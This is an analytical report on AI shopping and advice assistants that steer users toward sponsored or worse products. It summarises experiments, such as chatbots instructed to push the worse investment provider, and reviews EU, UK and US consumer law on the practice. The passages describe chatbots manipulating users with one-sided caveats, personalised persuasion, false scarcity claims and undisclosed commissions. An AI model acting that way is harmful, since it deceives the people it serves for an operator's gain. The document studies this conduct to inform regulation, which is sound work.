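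The group with subtle persuasion offers some firmer evidence because people were assigned to it at random. In that group, the gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, personalisation fell by about half, and caveats fell from 55 points to 38. The sponsored selection rate fell by 20.5 points, and by the equation's estimate, the change in strategies accounts for 11.8 of those points. But the instruction changed several strategies at once, so the result doesn't show which one mattered.

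### What steering cost the shopper

After choosing a book, participants in the e-book experiment could keep it or take $1 instead. The share who kept the book did not differ significantly between groups, whereas more people should have taken the dollar if the model had talked them into books they did not want. The share ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and was 33.1% after search and 37.6% after open persuasion.

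Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine conviction". It does suggest that people were not merely giving in to a pushy chatbot, but it is a weak test of harm. Most people in every group preferred one dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, so many of them can't have cared much which book they had. The test also measures whether the book was worth more than a dollar to them, while the harm from steering is missing a better book. Someone who ended up with a book worth $2 to them, but would have valued another at $5, would keep it, and the test would not detect the loss.

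The researchers then told everyone the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points after search, which could be chance, by 3.2 points after chat with placement, and by about 5 points in each group that had faced persuasion. In the open persuasion group, about 152 of the 404 people had initially kept their book. After the disclosure, 26 of them, or about one in six, gave it up, while five others switched to keeping theirs.

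The sponsorship evidently mattered to those who changed their minds, and they had first decided without knowing about it. The drop was just as large in the group with labels, who in principle did know. Perhaps hearing that an experiment was about manipulation is more alarming than reading the word "Sponsored". The drop therefore reflects both regret about the book and annoyance at the chatbot, and it cannot be converted into a sum of money.

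Two other experiments measured losses more directly. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary search. The others used ChatGPT, Gemini, or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer shoppers towards more expensive products within the budget. All three AI groups spent more than the search group. The increase was largest with the customised ChatGPT, at just over €1 on average, or about 7% of the budget.

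The higher-priced products did not have better Amazon ratings. Ratings are a rough measure of quality, and a T-shirt that lasts twice as long may have the same number of stars. Still, with pair B the shopper pays more for no visible gain.

Zac and Gal give two reasons for the higher spending. The first is that the chatbots favoured well-known brands, which often cost more, while Amazon's own search favours best sellers. The second is the wording of the advice. In one conversation, the assistant suggested paying more for a black T-shirt because "it might save you in the long run". Although they spent more, the shoppers with AI help reported less trust and more difficulty with the task than the search group.

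### When one choice is clearly worse

It is hard to prove that someone chose the wrong book or T-shirt. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by giving people a choice with a correct answer.

Participants first decided how many of their 100 tokens to invest in an index fund in each of six periods. They then chose between two providers whose funds followed the same fictitious index. Provider A charged 2 tokens per purchase and 9% of the final value. Provider B charged 6 tokens per purchase and 3% of the final value. For someone who invests *x* tokens each time, the final value is the growth of the index multiplied by:

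- (*x* − 2) × 0.91 with provider A
- (*x* − 6) × 0.97 with provider B

Provider A is better with 40 tokens (34.58 against 32.98), while provider B is better with 100 (91.18 against 89.18). They are equal at about 67 tokens. Because index growth is the same for both, the better provider for a given number of tokens remains better whatever the market does, so no attitude to risk could justify choosing the other.

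Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better of two providers. Others consulted a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers instructed it to promote one of the providers, chosen at random, but gave it no particular arguments to use. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, 87.2% of people chose correctly, compared with only 34.4% when it promoted the worse one.

For another group, the researchers presented the same chatbot as a service of the investor's bank and said that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on the investor's choice. These changes had no detectable effect on investors' choices. When the chatbot promoted the better provider, 90.0% chose correctly, compared with 35.2% when it promoted the worse one. But the researchers did not tell investors which choice earned the bonus. A "Sponsored" label does show which product the seller has an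 interest in promoting, so its weak effect in the e-book experiment is more worrying.

Greubel and colleagues also paid people to give the advice. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose the provider they had to promote.

| Source of advice | Chose correctly when the adviser promoted the better provider | Chose correctly when the adviser promoted the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot (both versions combined) | 88.6% | 34.8% |
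| Ordinary participants | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The chatbot clearly outdid ordinary participants. The comparison with financial advisers is less certain, because only 200 investors talked to an adviser and the advisers reported their own profession. The advisers' result was not statistically different from the chatbot's when both promoted the worse provider, and only weakly different when both promoted the better one. A small, cheap model seems to have done about as well as a working adviser typing in a chat window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a set of four political experiments in which human experts competed with AI in live conversations, had similar results.

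It is unclear why the chatbot did better than the human advisers. It sent about as many messages as they did and mostly used the same arguments about fees. GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness without being told who had given the advice, and scored the chatbot's at 6.2 out of 9 and the humans' at 4.7. Those scores statistically account for much of the chatbot's advantage, but GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results.

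Knowing the right choice did little to protect people from bad advice. Among those who had invested 67 tokens or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when the chatbot promoted the worse provider. People also did not seem to feel misled. On a five-point scale, those whose chatbot had promoted the worse provider rated the advice 3.75 on average, compared with 4.08 among those whose chatbot had promoted the better one. An operator that relied on satisfaction scores could easily overlook the difference.

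### Whether real shoppers would behave the same way

The most obvious objection is that participants had very little at stake. The books were free, and the researchers asked participants not to look them up elsewhere. Someone spending $800 on a laptop would probably read a few reviews. The sums in the investment experiment were also tiny. At the index's average growth, choosing the wrong provider cost an investor at most about 9 pence. Only Zac and Gal's shoppers gave up noticeable amounts of their own money, and the effect on them was more modest.

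Experiments outside shopping give mixed evidence on whether AI can influence higher-stakes decisions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) attached real stakes to decisions about finance, health and public policy in the US, the UK and India. Greubel and colleagues cite it as evidence that models with a goal can influence consequential decisions. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5.5, in an experiment with 572 people and found no such influence. Participants in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with the chatbot or another person, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave.

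That result is a reason not to assume that chatbots can talk anyone into anything. But shopping assistants mostly deal with questions like which of five unfamiliar novels someone would enjoy, and people often have a much less settled idea of that than of how generous they want to be. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

All four shopping and investment experiments also tested only a single occasion. Salvi and colleagues think a shopper who uses the same assistant every week might come to trust it more, or might become wary after a bad experience. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) used records of people's ordinary browsing and found that assistants can move users towards brands they had not engaged with before. These records are closer to real life than an experiment, but the researchers did not randomly assign which brands people saw,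 and someone who asks about running shoes may be about to visit a shoe shop anyway.

Another objection is that the researchers told the models to persuade. The 61.2% figure shows what a model can do under that instruction. Without it, the figure was 26.8%, and the experiment did not measure how many operators give such an instruction. However, models may steer shoppers with a weaker instruction or none. Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending in Zac and Gal's experiment without being told to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that most of 23 models in an earlier test recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after only a gentle nudge. Real advertisers could also persuade more shoppers than the e-book experiment did, because it picked its sponsored books at random. An operator can choose the sponsored product that best suits the user and then argue for it.

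Finally, the models tested are already out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the e-book experiment with the newest models or with expensive goods. Comparing GPT-4 in 2024 with the models of early 2026 does not show a trend, because the two experiments differed in almost everything else. The 61.2% can't be assumed to hold for headphones or for next year's assistants. The gap between placing a product first and arguing for it is a safer guide, since it appeared with all five models. It ranged from 19 points with GPT-5.2 to 43 with Qwen3, but with only about 80 people per model in each group, much of that variation could be chance.

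## What European Union law requires

In most of the persuasion groups in the e-book experiment, nobody told readers that the chatbot had a reason to favour certain titles. An operator that did the same to shoppers in the EU for money would very probably be breaking the law. The table lists the rules in the order an operator would check them. The last row is a proposed rule that is not yet binding.

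| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Assistants it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCPD | In force | Any that promotes or sells products to EU consumers | At least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, in coordinated cross-border cases |
| AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | Applies since 2 February 2025 | Any | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50 (telling people it is AI) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Any that talks to people | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
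| DSA, duties of very large services | In force; ChatGPT must comply from around the end of 2026 | Designated services with at least 45 million monthly EU users | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Any that promotes or sells products to EU consumers | 6% of worldwide turnover, in cases the Commission handles |

### Paid placement and ranking

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005 is the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. It works through 27 national laws and covers any business conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It also applies to traders outside the EU who target consumers inside it, as the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes. The directive less clearly covers advice from an assistant funded only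 by subscriptions, because that advice may not promote anyone's product. It does cover the assistant's claims about its own service, such as that it is "unbiased".

The directive's annex is the easiest part to check because it blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority has to prove only that a practice happened, not that it influenced anyone. Since 2022, the blacklist has included giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking.

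The $24 commission on pair B is such a payment if the operator lets it raise the pair's ranking. According to the recitals (introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation) of the directive that added this item, a higher commission counts if it specifically leads to a higher ranking. General listing fees do not count unless they are meant to buy rank. In the ranking formula from the first section, any weight *w* above zero lets the commission lift pair B, and the operator then has to disclose the payment. An instruction in the system prompt to favour partners should have the same legal result. If *w* is zero and the prompt does not mention partners, this item does not apply, even though the operator still earns the commission.

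For this rule, EU legislators defined ranking as the relative prominence a trader gives to products, whatever technology the trader uses to present them. They were thinking of lists of links, but the definition seems wide enough to include naming pair B first in a sentence, and perhaps describing it at twice the length.

Anyone who lets consumers search for products from different sellers must also explain the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance. This explanation must be directly and easily accessible from the page that shows the results. In a chat, a link under the answer would probably be enough. The operator does not have to publish its algorithm. The duty to explain the ranking does not apply to a shop that searches only its own stock.

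This is difficult for an operator that lets a language model do the ranking, because nobody can read off the model how much weight it gives each factor. The operator can at least describe what it controls, which is which feeds supply the candidates and whether price, stock and commission affect the order. If it writes "we rank by relevance" while its prompt favours partners, it makes a false statement as well as omitting the disclosure.

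The UCPD exempts general search engines from its duty to explain ranking. A 2019 regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses imposes a similar duty on them, but in 2025 the Commission proposed repealing that regulation. ChatGPT now counts as a search engine under the DSA, which defines the term in nearly the same way, so it is probably exempt from the UCPD duty. The exemption does not cover the UCPD's blacklist of banned practices, so ChatGPT must still disclose paid ranking.

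### False claims, and true ones that mislead

For conduct outside the blacklist, an authority usually has to show that the conduct was likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. The term covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Trento Sviluppo* (2013) that it also covers closely connected steps such as entering a shop. Opening pair B's product page in response to a misleading answer is the online equivalent, so the authority does not have to show that the shopper bought the headphones or lost money on them.

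The average consumer is traditionally defined as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In 2024 the Court accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases can affect such a person's decisions, which leaves room for experimental evidence. If a regulator found a gap as wide as the e-book experiment's between the effects of placing a product first and arguing for it, it would have good evidence that the wording of an answer had changed decisions. It would still have to show that the wording misled.

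A misleading action is a false statement about something such as a product's price, main characteristics or availability, or a presentation of these that deceives even though every fact in it is correct. Clear examples are saying "only two left" when the shop has two hundred pairs, which misstates availability and hurries the shopper, and saying "rated 4.8" when the rating is 3.9. Since September 2026, the blacklist has also included false claims about how long a product lasts in normal use, so the assistant cannot invent a five-year life for pair B's ear pads.

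A practice can be misleading even if the operator did not intend to mislead. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company mistakenly gave one customer a wrong date, and the Court held that this was a misleading practice even though the customer could have found the right date elsewhere. This is probably the most important judgment for shopping assistants, because language models make this sort of isolated, unintended error. An operator cannot defend itself by saying that the model made up the information, though this may well affect how severely an authority responds.

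The directive allows ordinary exaggeration that nobody takes literally, so a trader can safely advertise with "Let pair B's velvety sound carry you home". If a shopper asks for advice and the assistant replies "Pair B sounds richer than pair A", that looks more like a factual comparison, and authorities can ask a trader for evidence that its factual claims are accurate.

The one-sided warning about pair A's ear pads breaks the directive in two ways. Its overall presentation deceives, although each sentence is true, and it leaves out information the average consumer needs for an informed decision, which is a misleading omission. Hiding such information, or giving it unclearly or too late, is also a misleading omission. Authorities must allow for limits of space and time in the medium, which could help an operator whose assistant speaks through a small loudspeaker. But an assistant that writes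 three sentences about the carrying case in a chat window could also fit in one about the ear pads.

Failing to make commercial intent clear is also an omission, unless the intent is apparent from the context. This rule covers some arrangements that the blacklist misses. Suppose the operator's ranking ignores commission, but the model, after naming both pairs, promotes the one that earns the operator a commission. No one has paid for a higher rank, but the shopper still mistakes a sales pitch for advice. A sponsored agent that a user reaches by clicking on an advertisement is less likely to break the rule at first, but the user may forget the advertisement after twenty friendly messages, so the operator would be wise to keep the seller's name on the screen.

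### Pressure

The directive's rules on aggressive practices cover harassment, coercion and undue influence that significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. An assistant that asks once, "Are you sure you want to settle for worse sound?" applies far too little pressure to break these rules. Asking again after every refusal might break them, because persistence is one of the factors that authorities must consider.

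Another factor is whether the trader knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. If a shopper tells the assistant about a recent bereavement and the assistant uses it to sell the more expensive pair, the operator could argue that it was not "aware" of the misfortune because no employee had read the chat. A court might not accept this argument, because the operator stored the message and built the system that acted on it, and it would be odd if automating the sales talk removed the operator's responsibility for it.

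### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

The conditions are much stricter than the UCPD's. For the first ban, an authority has to establish all of the following:

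- The system uses one of the listed techniques.
- The objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People consequently take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A false stock notice for pair B could meet the first three. It would almost certainly fail the fourth, because the shopper loses only $20. Under the Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published in February 2025, financial harm counts, and authorities should consider its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the people affected are. One example of exploitation in the guidelines is a system that targets people in severe financial difficulty with predatory financial products. A shopping assistant that talked people with gambling debts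 into expensive credit could be a similar case.

Article 5 also covers harm to groups. An assistant that costs a million shoppers $20 each has taken $20 million from them, but it is uncertain whether many small losses add up to significant harm in law. I don't expect the first large case under Article 5 to be about a purchase like headphones.

Intent matters less than the word "purposefully" suggests, because a technique's effect on behaviour can suffice even if that effect was not the objective. The guidelines acknowledge that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. They also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, and the Act's recitals exempt common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with other law. So an operator that complies with the UCPD will rarely risk breaching Article 5, and even one that violates the UCPD will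 often fall short of Article 5's threshold.

### Telling people that they are talking to AI

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design them so that people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The exception is when this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, so a retailer that licenses a model and builds its own branded assistant should assume that the duty applies to it.

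The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the EU has finalised its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act. On AI, the package mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which do not normally include shopping assistants.

A line reading "You are chatting with an AI assistant" is enough to comply with Article 50, and for something called ChatGPT even that may be unnecessary. An assistant with a human name and photograph in a retailer's help window poses a more serious risk. Article 50 does not address the conflict of interest, however. It ensures the shopper learns that a machine is recommending pair B, but disclosure of the $24 commission still depends on the UCPD.

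### What ChatGPT's designation changes

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries and places the heaviest duties on the largest. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of "very large online search engines" on 31 August 2026. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. That would be 31 December if notification came on the day of the decision, but published start dates range from late December 2026 to January 2027.

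OpenAI will then have to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and reduce those it finds. The risks listed in the DSA include harm to fundamental rights, among them consumer protection. OpenAI must also examine how its algorithms and ad selection systems contribute to these risks. To do this honestly, it would have to examine whether ChatGPT steers people towards sellers who pay. It will also have to pay an independent auditor to check its compliance once a year.

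The DSA also requires a public, searchable repository of advertisements. For each advertisement, the repository must show the content, the advertiser, who paid for it, the dates it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. It must keep each entry for a year after the advertisement was last shown. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks, and outside audits of assistants may eventually rely on this access.

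The repository's usefulness depends on how the DSA defines an advertisement, which is information that someone has paid specifically to promote. That clearly includes a labelled box for pair B under the answer. But if the answer itself praises pair B because of a commission on sales, OpenAI or any other operator could argue that nobody paid for that text. If that argument succeeded, the most persuasive promotion would be missing from the public record. The definition also refers only to advertisements on "online platforms", although the duty to keep a repository expressly binds large search engines too. The drafters presumably did not mean to exempt search engines from that duty through the definition.

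In the DSA, an "online platform" is a service that stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or a marketplace. Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Article 26 requires them to label advertisements, and Article 27 requires them to explain their recommender systems. None of these articles applies to a search engine as such. ChatGPT's designation therefore subjects it to the audits and risk assessments but not to the ban on manipulative design. Amazon's marketplace is an online platform, so an assistant built into it is subject to the ban as well.

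Even for platforms, Article 25 has limited reach, because it does not apply to practices that the UCPD or the EU's data protection regulation already covers, and the UCPD covers most manipulation that ends in a sale. SVR Verbraucherfragen's *Perspectives for a Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a policy brief from Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs, cites Article 25 as an example of a rule with unclear scope.

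### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission's proposal of 11 November 2026 would repeal the UCPD and re-enact its substance as a regulation, which applies directly in all member states. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) argues that enforcement is the real reason for the change. At present the Commission coordinates national authorities and cannot fine anyone under consumer law. It wants to investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, but it can enforce only directly applicable rules. Non-EU companies would have to appoint a legal representative in the EU, according to *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (Xinhua, 2026).

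The first important change for shopping assistants is Article 10, which would forbid any trader to design, organise or operate an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, including the operators of chatbots. Buttons and product cards are certainly part of an "interface", but it is less clear whether the text of a conversation is, so the carried-over rules on misleading and aggressive practices are a safer legal basis for dealing with the model's own words.

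*Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) reports that the blacklist would grow to 62 items, ten of them dark patterns. These dark patterns include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making the highlighted option look like the only one. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) adds fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse their decisions, and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Two of the headphones examples would become much easier to prosecute. An authority could act on a false "Only two left" without discussing the average consumer, and on "Are you sure you want to settle for worse sound?" without proving a position of power. The Commission could also add dark patterns to the list by itself, whereas today any change needs new legislation.

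Article 12 would ban advertising targeted by profiling (the automated use of personal data to assess someone) if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or if the profile uses sensitive data such as health or religion. If a shopper once told an assistant about their hearing loss, a trader could not use that to target them with advertisements for pair B. Online platforms already have similar rules under the DSA, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 omits it.

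Article 13, on personalised prices, is narrower still. It would ban prices based on profiling if they are reasonably likely to cause harm and the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. An assistant that quoted $130 to an adult who is not vulnerable, because it inferred a good salary from earlier chats, would not break this rule, though existing law requires the seller to tell consumers when an automated decision has personalised the price. Neither article would require a trader to collect more data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable.

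### The rule for assistants that buy

Articles 26 and 27 are new to EU consumer law. They concern "automated systems", which Article 3 defines as software that can act and take decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding contracts, without human intervention. The definition does not depend on the AI Act's. It may even cover simple tools that follow fixed rules, such as one that reorders detergent, and it still covers a system whose user approves every purchase, as Dolejš explains.

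Article 26 would apply to any trader that offers such a system to consumers, whether a retailer or an independent agent. Financial services are outside it. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by two lawyers at the Irish firm William Fry, gives the fullest account of how it would work:

1. On first use, the consumer must expressly choose one of three settings: confirm every contract, confirm only certain contracts according to criteria such as a maximum price, or confirm none.
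2. The consumer can change the setting at any time.
3. Where the setting calls for confirmation, the agent must first present key information about the contract, including the price and the identity of the seller.
4. Whatever the setting, the agent must disclose any money its provider gets for suggesting a contract, and any conflict of interest involving the seller, and must then wait for the consumer to confirm.

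The last rule is in Article 26(4)(b). Suppose our shopper has chosen to confirm only purchases above $150 and tells the agent to buy some headphones. The agent can order pair A for $100 at once. Before ordering pair B for $120, it must disclose the payment from the seller and get the shopper's approval, even though the price is within the limit. Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty "written as a product specification" and concludes that only agents without a conflict of interest could buy on their own.

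As a useful side effect, the rule should make agents funded by commission a worse product than agents funded by subscriptions, because people choose an autonomous agent to avoid interruptions. According to Dolejš, Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück whose work the Commission's impact assessment cites, regards these articles as the most innovative part of the proposal. Busch says the disclosure duty should stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a set of expert comments on the proposal, he adds that neither the DSA nor the AI Act regulates buying agents.

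The first of two weaknesses is that the special duty applies only to assistants that can conclude contracts. An assistant that only recommends pair B and links to the shop would remain under the general rules, even if the same commission had shaped the same advice. Most of the steering measured in the experiments was in advice of this kind.

The second is timing. The agent makes its disclosure when it proposes the contract, and by then it may have spent ten messages explaining why pair A is a poor choice. The e-book experiment suggests that a disclosure does little to counter such arguments, even when people see it before they choose. Confirmation guarantees that a person looks at the purchase, but that person may not have received a fair account of the alternatives.

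The recitals give a merchant's product preferences as an example of a conflict, so if a shop prefers pair B for its higher margin, the shop's own assistant would apparently have to stop and say so. But nearly every shop earns more on some products than on others. If any difference in margin counts as a conflict, retailers' assistants could hardly ever buy without asking, and shoppers would learn to dismiss the notice without reading it. Parliament and the Council should settle which differences count before the text becomes law.

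Legal 500 also mentions Article 27, which would ease duties to provide information when software acts on both sides of a sale. It also mentions recitals confirming that consumers keep their rights even if they let an agent make every decision.

The new rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, which is short, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, for a law that requires redesigned interfaces across the consumer internet. Negotiations come first, and the act should be fully binding by 2030 at the latest, according to a timetable that Busch and colleagues cite. An operator that builds an assistant today should design it for the UCPD and keep a record of which sellers pay for what, since it would need that record to comply with Article 26 anyway.

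### The debate about the proposal

The academics who commented on the day of publication were broadly favourable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome several clarifications, including that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. That would matter for an assistant that pads its conversations to keep people chatting. They criticise the act's title, because the act would govern selling in shops and on doorsteps as well as online. More substantially, they object that the Commission could update only the digital items on the blacklist. They would extend this power to the whole list, so that the law does not depend on which technology a trader uses. They leave for later analysis whether the proposal protects people well enough against AI agents.

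Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, welcomes the blacklist but objects that the proposal leaves too much to users. Under Article 17, the main example, companies would mostly have to let users switch off addictive features such as autoplay, endless scrolling and certain AI interactions. The Commission considered but rejected having attention-maximising features off by default, partly to avoid disrupting business models, although 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that annoy people and eventually lead to proposals to weaken the law. Article 26 could have the same problem, because a shopper who has to choose a confirmation setting before the first purchase may pick one just to get past the question.

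The two commentaries disagree about vulnerable consumers. The UCPD lists infirmity, age and credulity as sources of vulnerability, and the proposal would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues read this as progress because it recognises that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal takes it as a sign that being vulnerable is no longer enough. Both have a point. The current list does not mention circumstances, but the UCPD's recitals present it as a set of examples, so a court can already go beyond it. Under the new wording, a shopper who is merely tired, lonely or short of money might not meet the gravity test. A chatbot is well placed to notice these states, so the narrower reading would weaken protection for buyers who use assistants.

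Industry groups say that existing law is enough, or nearly so. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, wanted the EU to enforce current rules more strongly and avoid duplicating them (Peters, 2026, *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*). It repeated the objection when the Act's text appeared (Peters, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*). In a statement carried by EUbusiness (*Digital Fairness Act*, 2026), three European retail associations also asked legislators to concentrate on enforcement and "genuine regulatory gaps". Svenskt Näringsliv makes the same case on behalf of Swedish employers in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*.

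SVR Verbraucherfragen replies in its brief that enforcement "can only be as good as the rules to be enforced". Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that current law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that this has not stopped it from spreading, and blames the complex assessments regulators must make in each case. Others wanted the Commission to go further. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) proposed widening the UCPD's general clause so that exploiting the gap in knowledge and power between a company and its users would itself breach the professional care that traders owe consumers.

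Industry is largely right that current law covers the conduct in the headphones example. The false stock notice, the selective caveat and the hidden payment for rank are all already unlawful, and the new act would mainly make the false stock notice easier to prove. But industry is wrong about assistants that make purchases, because nothing in current EU consumer law clearly requires an agent with a standing instruction to ask its user before buying a product its operator is paid to promote.

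## What UK and US law requires

Neither the UK nor the US has a law specifically for shopping assistants. Both apply their general bans on misleading consumers to what software tells a shopper, much as they would to what a salesperson says. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has told businesses in some detail what it expects of their AI agents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has not, so US operators must rely mainly on a 1983 policy statement and a settlement with a loan-comparison website.

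### British law and its penalties

The UK's rules on unfair selling, in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), took effect in April 2025 and mostly carry over what the UK had adopted from the UCPD as an EU member. The false stock notice and the one-sided warning about ear pads are therefore unlawful in the UK for much the same reasons as in the EU. The carried-over rules do not include the EU's blanket ban on undisclosed payments for rank, which applied only from 2022, after the UK had left. The CMA would probably have to treat a hidden commission as a misleading omission and show that it was likely to change shoppers' decisions.

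The act changed how the law is enforced more than what it requires. The CMA used to have to take a business to court, but it can now decide for itself that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover, as Ashurst's *Free agent?* (2026) explains. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* (2026), these powers cover AI agents' conduct in the same way as human conduct.

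### The CMA's guidance, step by step

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published on 9 March 2026, starts from the principle that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A headphone shop that licenses a chatbot is therefore responsible if the chatbot gives a false stock level. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for wrong information its chatbot had given a passenger.

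The business should consider telling customers that they are dealing with AI, and should tell them if knowing this might affect their decisions. This is more flexible than the equivalent rule in the EU's AI Act. The business should also avoid overstating what the AI does. For example, the claim "Our AI compares the whole market" would mislead shoppers if the AI reads product feeds from only 40 shops.

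Before release, the business should train the agent to comply with consumer law and test it. The CMA counts choosing the agent's data and writing its prompts as training. The agent must respect customers' legal rights, such as the right to cancel, and must not mislead people by what it says or leaves out.

The testing methods the CMA mentions include unit tests, which check one small behaviour at a time, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different customers and compare the results. An operator that runs A/B tests should compare accuracy, returns and complaints as well as sales, or it may keep a version that sells more because it misleads customers.

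Once the agent is in use, the CMA wants "a human in the loop" who actively checks its decisions. In the CMA's examples, someone with appropriate experience regularly reviews how the agent responds to different queries, along with complaints and feedback. This suggests that the CMA does not expect a person to approve every reply, which would be impossible across thousands of simultaneous chats.

If the agent misleads people, the business should act quickly, for example by changing the prompts. Speed matters most when the agent reaches many people or deals with vulnerable customers. The CMA sets no deadline, but warns that acting slowly may break the law.

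### The deal-comparison example

One of the CMA's examples is very close to a shopping assistant. A comparison service's AI agent asks customers for their preferences, then recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results should be accurate and match what the customer asked for. The service should also disclose how much of the market it covered, what data it searched, any particular limitations, how it ranks results and what links it has with suppliers.

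Suppose a shopper asks an AI shopping agent for the cheapest headphones that block train noise, with a limit of $110. The agent searches 40 shops, five of which pay its operator a commission. It finds pair A at $100 and pair B at $120. Pair B is over the limit and is not the cheapest, so recommending it would be wrong even if the agent disclosed a commission on it.

If the agent recommends pair A, it still has to explain how it chose that pair. It could write: "I checked this morning's prices at 40 shops, not including Amazon, and ranked them by total price. Five of these shops pay us if you buy, but this does not affect the order." These two sentences cover everything on the CMA's list, provided the last claim is true. If the agent keeps recommending headphones above buyers' price limits, the business has to correct the agent's prompts or the way it filters results.

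Most shopping advice is harder than identifying the cheapest product, because "best" has no single right answer. A service that recommends the best headphones would have to state its criteria. The CMA does not explain how to describe the ranking method when a language model ranks products without a formula.

### What the CMA says about steering

The CMA's research report *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), published the same day, discusses the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" and could steer people towards products that are more profitable but suit them less, possibly at higher prices. The CMA sees a greater risk of manipulation where businesses optimise agents for engagement or sales, and expects personalisation to make steering less visible. It considers it "likely to be unlawful" for an agent to steer, pressure or mislead consumers in ways that harm their economic interests.

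The report does not measure how often agents do this or what it costs shoppers, so the experiments with e-books and investment funds are better evidence on that point. The CMA also found that shopping agents were still at an early stage, mostly searching, comparing and starting simple actions that the user confirms. It calls existing law a strong foundation but acknowledges new questions about whether the current framework is fit for purpose.

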